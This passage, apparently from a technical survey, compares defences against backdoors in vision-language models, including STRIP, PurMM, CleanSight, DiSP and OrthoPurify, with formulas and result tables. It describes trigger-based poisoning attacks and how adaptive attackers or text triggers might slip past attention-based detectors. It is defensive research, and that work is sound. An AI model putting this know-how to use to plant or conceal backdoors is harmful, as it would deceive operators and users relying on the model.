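4. If the trigger is unknown, rehearse the repair on a model with a known backdoor. The defender can fine-tune the official base model on similar data with a harmless trigger of their own, then repair it with exactly the same settings. A failure is a good reason to reject the method. A success is weaker evidence, because the real backdoor may work differently.

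5. Run the scanner again if it flagged the original model. A lower score is encouraging but doesn't prove that the backdoor has gone, since the repair may have removed only the signal that the scanner measures.

6. Accept the repaired model only if it passes both the utility and trigger tests. Otherwise, the safer choice is to return to the official base model and fine-tune it on trusted data. If the trigger is unknown and a successful attack could cause serious harm, that may be the better choice even when the repaired model passes.

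## Neutralising triggers while the model is in use

Someone who must run a suspect VLM without changing its weights can still try to neutralise triggers in each input. Most recent methods find the part of the image that captures the model's attention and weaken it before the model answers. This slows every query and may remove details from a clean image that the answer depends on. The backdoor also stays in the weights, so the protection ends when the defence stops running. These methods need access to the model's attention weights, so customers with only API access cannot use them.

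### STRIP and the trouble with free text

STRIP, a 2019 defence for image classifiers, looks for predictions that are suspiciously hard to disturb. The defender blends the input with, say, 100 clean images, one at a time, and runs the classifier on each blend. The classifier is usually unsure about a cat blended with a truck. If the input contains a trigger that survives blending, the classifier stays confident in the attacker's label. STRIP calculates the average entropy over $N$ blends,

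$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c} p_{n,c}\log_2 p_{n,c},$$

where $p_{n,c}$ is the probability of label $c$ for blend $n$. If the classifier is split evenly between three labels, a blend contributes about 1.6 bits, but if it is 99% sure of one label, the blend contributes only about 0.1. STRIP rejects inputs whose average falls below a threshold set on clean data.

Wan, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* that STRIP depends on assumptions about models with a single type of input. With free text, STRIP could also reject a harmless question such as "Is a tomato a fruit?", because a VLM should give the same confident answer whatever the image shows. It could miss TrojVLM, which inserts a phrase into an otherwise normal caption, because the rest of the caption would still change from blend to blend. STRIP can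 also be slow. If one caption takes 1.5 seconds, processing 100 blends one at a time takes two and a half minutes.

### Changing the pixels

Other defences alter the image and let the model answer as usual. Zhang and colleagues tested five of these on LLaVA-1.5-7B, including blurring, rotation and ZIP, which blurs an image and then reconstructs it with a generative model. ZIP did best on VQAv2, but the attack success rate stayed between 74% and 95% for five of the six attacks.

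Altering a clean image can set off a backdoor. When Zhang and colleagues mirrored, shrank and rotated clean Flickr8k images, a model backdoored with ISSBA often produced the attacker's phrase, and its CIDEr score fell from 131.5 to 72.4.

SRD, a 2025 defence for VLMs, uses reinforcement learning to decide how to perturb the image. A learned perturbation might disrupt a trigger with less damage than blurring the whole image, but this depends on whether the reward also penalises lost detail. None of the comparisons in this section includes SRD, so they don't show whether it improves on the attention-based methods.

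Zhang and colleagues found that LLaVA's backdoors were much more sensitive to changes in attention. When they spread the attention on the image evenly across its tokens, the backdoor stopped working even though the trigger's pixels were still there. BYE uses a similar signal, attention collapse, to filter training data.

### PurMM

*PurMM* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AAAI conference, removes the image tokens that attract the most attention. Its design follows from an observation about backdoored models: attention looks fairly normal in the early layers and concentrates on the trigger in the deeper ones. For each query, PurMM works as follows:

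1. Run the model on the image and question. In each layer, average the attention weights over the heads, then calculate how much attention each image token $j$ receives from itself and the tokens after it:

$$v_j = \frac{1}{T-j+1}\sum_{i=j}^{T} \bar A_{i,j},$$

where $T$ is the length of the sequence and $\bar A_{i,j}$ is the average weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$.

2. In each layer, divide the image tokens into clusters by their $v_j$ and mark the cluster with the highest average as suspicious. Combine the suspicious tokens from all layers.

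3. Take the tokens marked in the deeper half of the layers as reference points. Keep a suspicious token on the list only if it lies within the three-by-three block around a reference point.

4. Set the remaining suspicious tokens to zero and let the model answer again.

For example, suppose the deeper layers mark a two-by-two square in LLaVA's grid of 576 tokens. The blocks around those four tokens cover 16 tokens, so PurMM zeroes at most those 16. It ignores a token in a far corner that only an early layer marked.

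Jiang and colleagues tested PurMM with a small black square as the trigger, a fixed refusal as the target and a poisoning rate of 10%. Scores are CIDEr for Flickr30k and accuracy for the other tasks. The last column gives the score on triggered inputs after purification, which shows how well the model recovers the correct answer.

| Model and task | ASR (%) | Clean score | Score on triggered inputs |
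|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 99.6 to 0.8 | 87.3 to 84.6 | 83.9 |
| LLaVA, IconQA | 84.4 to 4.0 | 82.3 to 80.1 | 72.6 |
| LLaVA, Flickr30k | 83.0 to 5.4 | 71.2 to 66.2 | 65.4 |
| InternVL, ScienceQA | 97.5 to 8.5 | 97.9 to 90.3 | – |
| InternVL, IconQA | 93.1 to 31.5 | 97.2 to 93.9 | – |
| InternVL, Flickr30k | 85.5 to 27.3 | 47.8 to 46.2 | – |

LLaVA recovered well, scoring almost as high on triggered ScienceQA images as on clean ones under the same defence. The third step seems to matter a lot for this recovery, since leaving it out lowered the recovered Flickr30k score from 65.4 to 47.5. InternVL was harder to protect, and more than a quarter of attacks still succeeded on two of its three tasks.

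Jiang and colleagues say that clean performance with PurMM stays close to the original, but InternVL lost 7.6 points on ScienceQA. Some loss is inherent in the method because PurMM does not test whether an image contains a trigger. Clustering always produces a group with the highest attention, so PurMM removes something from clean images too.

In further tests on LLaVA with ScienceQA, the ASR stayed below 6% with a logo as the trigger and with two or three patches in one image. Clean accuracy was lower in these tests, at 78.1% for the logo. Without the undefended scores for those models, it's unclear whether PurMM or the backdoor training lowered it. All the triggers were small local patterns, the only kind PurMM is meant to stop.

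### CleanSight

CleanSight, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in their CVPR 2026 paper on test-time attention purification, is designed to leave clean images unchanged. It first checks whether an input is suspicious and removes image tokens only if it is.

The detector compares the attention on the image with the attention on the text prompt. For each attention head, it uses the weights $\alpha_j$ from the last token in the sequence to calculate

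$$s = \frac{\sum_{j\in\text{image}}\alpha_j}{\sum_{j\in\text{prompt}}\alpha_j}.$$

In the middle layers of a VLM, the text usually gets more attention than the image. Zhang and colleagues found that a trigger reverses this, an effect they call attention stealing. For example, if a head's attention changes from 20% on the image and 50% on the prompt to 60% and 20%, the image-to-prompt ratio rises from 0.4 to 3.

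For LLaVA-1.5-7B, CleanSight collects these ratios from layers 10 to 12, which have 32 heads each, for a total of 96. It measures how far they are from normal with

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_{h=1}^{96}\left(\frac{s_h-\mu_h}{\sigma_h}\right)^2},$$

where $\mu_h$ and $\sigma_h$ are the mean and standard deviation for head $h$ over 200 clean examples. A typical clean input has a $d$ of about $\sqrt{96}$, or 9.8. If the head in the example normally has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2, it is 13 standard deviations from normal, which alone raises $d$ to about 16. CleanSight flags an input if its $d$ exceeds the 99th percentile of the clean examples.

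For a flagged input, CleanSight finds every image token that receives an attention weight above 0.0001 from at least one head in layer 12. It then blocks attention to those tokens in all later layers for the rest of the answer. Blocking after layer 12 is early enough to prevent the attack, because in an example that Zhang and colleagues traced, the attacker's word overtook the correct one only in layers 24 to 32.

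The threshold of 0.0001 looks very low. If a head spreads 20% of its attention evenly over 576 image tokens, each gets about 0.00035, which is above the threshold, so CleanSight would block the whole image. After comparing thresholds, Zhang and colleagues recommend 0.001, but they used 0.0001 in their main tests. They suggest that pruning does little harm because the model has already extracted much of the image's information by the middle layers.

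### What CleanSight costs on clean inputs

Zhang and colleagues tested CleanSight against six attacks on each of four datasets. The ASR was at least 92% in every case without a defence and at most 4.74% with CleanSight. Clean scores varied more:

| Dataset | Score | Highest ASR with CleanSight (%) | Change in clean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | VQA score | 3.14 | −2.9 to +1.3 |
| OK-VQA | VQA score | 4.74 | −6.1 to +0.4 |
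| COCO | CIDEr | 0.39 | −2.4 to 0.0 |
| Flickr8k | CIDEr | 4.65 | −18.3 to −2.1 |

The changes for VQAv2 and OK-VQA exclude the VLOOD attack because its two undefended scores appear to be swapped. In the published figures, CleanSight raises one score by 11.3 points and lowers the other by 13.3. Swapping the undefended scores changes these to drops of 1.6 and 0.4 points, in line with the other results.

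Zhang and colleagues describe clean utility as almost identical with and without the defence, which is fair for COCO but not for every result on OK-VQA or Flickr8k. On Qwen2-VL-7B, VQA scores fell by 2.0 to 6.0 points. The newer Qwen3-VL did better. In the supplement, Zhang and colleagues report an ASR of 0% for four model sizes from 2 to 32 billion parameters, with an average fall of only 0.7 points.

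When CleanSight ran without its detector and pruned every input, clean VQA scores on VQAv2 were 9 to 14 points lower than with the full method. In tests at several poisoning rates, the detector wrongly flagged 1% to 7% of clean inputs. At a false-alarm rate of 4%, a loss of 10 points on each flagged input would lower the average clean score by only 0.4 points.

False alarms must have been more common in the worst OK-VQA test, where the score fell by 6.1 points. If the model gives the same answers to all unflagged inputs, CleanSight must have altered at least 6% of the clean inputs, even if every altered answer went from completely right to completely wrong.

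Zhang and colleagues' evidence on recovery is less precise than PurMM's. They plot VQA scores on triggered inputs and describe them as nearly equal to clean scores at a threshold of 0.001, but the experiment assumes a detector that makes no mistakes.

### Attackers who know about the defence

An adaptive attacker could train the backdoor to keep attention looking normal. Zhang and colleagues tried this in three ways: lowering the ratio of image to text attention, keeping $d$ close to its clean values, and spreading attention evenly over the image. CleanSight still reduced the ASR to 0% for the patch and blended triggers, and to 7.4% in the worst case, ISSBA. It also kept the ASR to at most 2.7% at a poisoning rate of 1%.

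An attacker might avoid these defences more simply by putting the trigger in the text. All the attacks in the CleanSight and PurMM tests use image triggers. CleanSight's detector might flag a rare word that draws attention away from the image, since $d$ also rises when the ratios are unusually low. But pruning image tokens would leave the word in the prompt, so the backdoor could still activate.

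### Small text and small objects

Some ordinary questions make a model concentrate on a tiny part of the image, much as a trigger does. To read a serial number or find a distant traffic light, the model may have to rely on only a few tokens, since an object that covers 1% of the image corresponds to about six of LLaVA's 576. PurMM could zero exactly the tokens the model needs. CleanSight could flag the question because the image receives unusually high attention, then block the part that contains the answer.

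Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues used a benchmark dedicated to small text or small objects. VQAv2 includes some questions about both, but Zhang and colleagues report only overall scores. InternVL's drop on ScienceQA could be an early sign of the problem, since many ScienceQA diagrams and maps have small labels, but this is only a guess without scores for each question type.

An evaluator can test for this damage by running the same questions with the defence on and off. TextVQA, a public benchmark of questions about writing in photographs, would cover small text. COCO's annotations give each object's area, so the evaluator can group questions by object size. The evaluator should also record how many clean inputs CleanSight flags on each task. A threshold calibrated on everyday photographs should flag about 1% of similar photographs, but it could flag a much larger share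 of receipts or technical drawings.

### Masking in diffusion language models

The February 2026 paper by Wan and colleagues applies a related idea to multimodal diffusion language models. These models start with a fully masked answer and fill in its tokens over several steps, instead of generating them from left to right. Because they are trained on masked text, they can also work when some image tokens are masked.

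Their method, Diffusion Self-Purification (DiSP), scores each image token by how much masking it would change the model's first predictions:

$$s_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta e_i^\top J_i^\top F J_i\,\Delta e_i.$$

Here $\Delta e_i$ is the difference between image token $i$ and the mask, $J_i$ describes how the model's outputs respond to that token, and $F$ is a matrix calculated from the output probabilities. DiSP masks the highest-scoring 30% or 50% of tokens, depending on the model.

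The complete DiSP method is a repair rather than a run-time defence. It uses the masked images to have the backdoored model write a new answer for every training example, then fine-tunes the model on the original images with these new answers. The defender therefore needs the training data and has to retrain the model.

Wan and colleagues tested LLaDA-V and LaViDa with a black patch as the trigger. The poisoning rate was 20%, except for misclassification on LaViDa, where it was 40%. Clean scores are accuracy on MMMU. Unusually for this literature, the results include a clean version of each model for comparison, which scored 49.1 for LLaDA-V and 43.6 for LaViDa.

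| Model and goal | ASR (%) | Clean score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-V, refusal | 98.5 to 1.0 | 48.4 to 49.4 |
| LLaDA-V, inserted text | 92.5 to 0.5 | 49.6 to 49.2 |
| LLaDA-V, dog described as boat | 94.5 to 0.5 | 47.2 to 47.6 |
| LaViDa, refusal | 93.5 to 1.5 | 41.6 to 43.4 |
| LaViDa, inserted text | 93.5 to 0.0 | 41.9 to 43.0 |
| LaViDa, dog described as boat | 90.0 to 1.0 | 41.3 to 41.3 |

Keeping the triggered images was important. When Wan and colleagues removed every poisoned example and retrained on the rest, LLaDA-V's refusal backdoor still worked 95.0% of the time. The retraining probably started from the backdoored model, so it shared the usual weakness of clean fine-tuning, which tends to leave backdoors in place.

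After the repair, DiSP adds no delay to queries. Someone who can't retrain could use only the masking step, but the model would lose more of its performance on clean inputs. With 45% of the image tokens masked, LLaDA-V kept about 89% to 91% of its MMMU score. The main results measure only whether the attacker's behaviour has gone, not how accurate the answers to triggered images are.

### Run-time defence or one-off repair

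Yang and colleagues compared OrthoPurify, their method for repairing model weights, with two run-time methods, PurMM and CleanSight. The comparison used the same backdoored LLaVA models, 512 COCO images, and the official code for both run-time methods.

| Method | ASR, BadNet (%) | ASR, TrojVLM (%) | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.4 | 100.0 | 1.47 s |
| PurMM | 0.0 | 50.0 | 4.69 s |
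| CleanSight | 0.0 | 11.7 | 2.20 s |
| OrthoPurify | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.47 s |

Yang and colleagues think TrojVLM is harder for the run-time methods because most of the caption stays normal, so the change in attention is smaller. OrthoPurify takes about 50 seconds once. Dividing this by the extra time per query gives the point at which the repair becomes cheaper:

$$\frac{50}{4.69-1.47}\approx 16 \text{ queries for PurMM},\qquad \frac{50}{2.20-1.47}\approx 68 \text{ for CleanSight}.$$

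For a service with 10,000 queries a day, PurMM would add about nine hours of computing time every day and CleanSight about two.

These figures come from the developers of a competing method, so they need independent confirmation. Three of them also worked on CleanSight, so careless use of it is less likely. But the 11.7% conflicts with the CleanSight paper, which reports an ASR of 0% for TrojVLM on COCO. The poisoning rate could explain the difference, since it was 10% in the comparison and 50% in the CleanSight paper. Heavier poisoning may have made the trigger's effect on attention easier to detect.

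The comparison also omits clean scores for PurMM and CleanSight, so it can't show which method preserves utility best. And the 50 seconds don't include finding 64 clean examples or checking the repaired model, which could take much longer than the repair itself.

Repair still looks like the better choice for anyone who can change the weights and has the official base model. Otherwise, CleanSight is probably better than PurMM for image triggers, because it is faster and leaves most clean inputs alone. The operator should calibrate it on images and questions from the actual service. It's also worth saving flagged inputs, with users' permission, because an odd pattern shared by several of them may be the trigger, and knowing the trigger would make a targeted repair possible.
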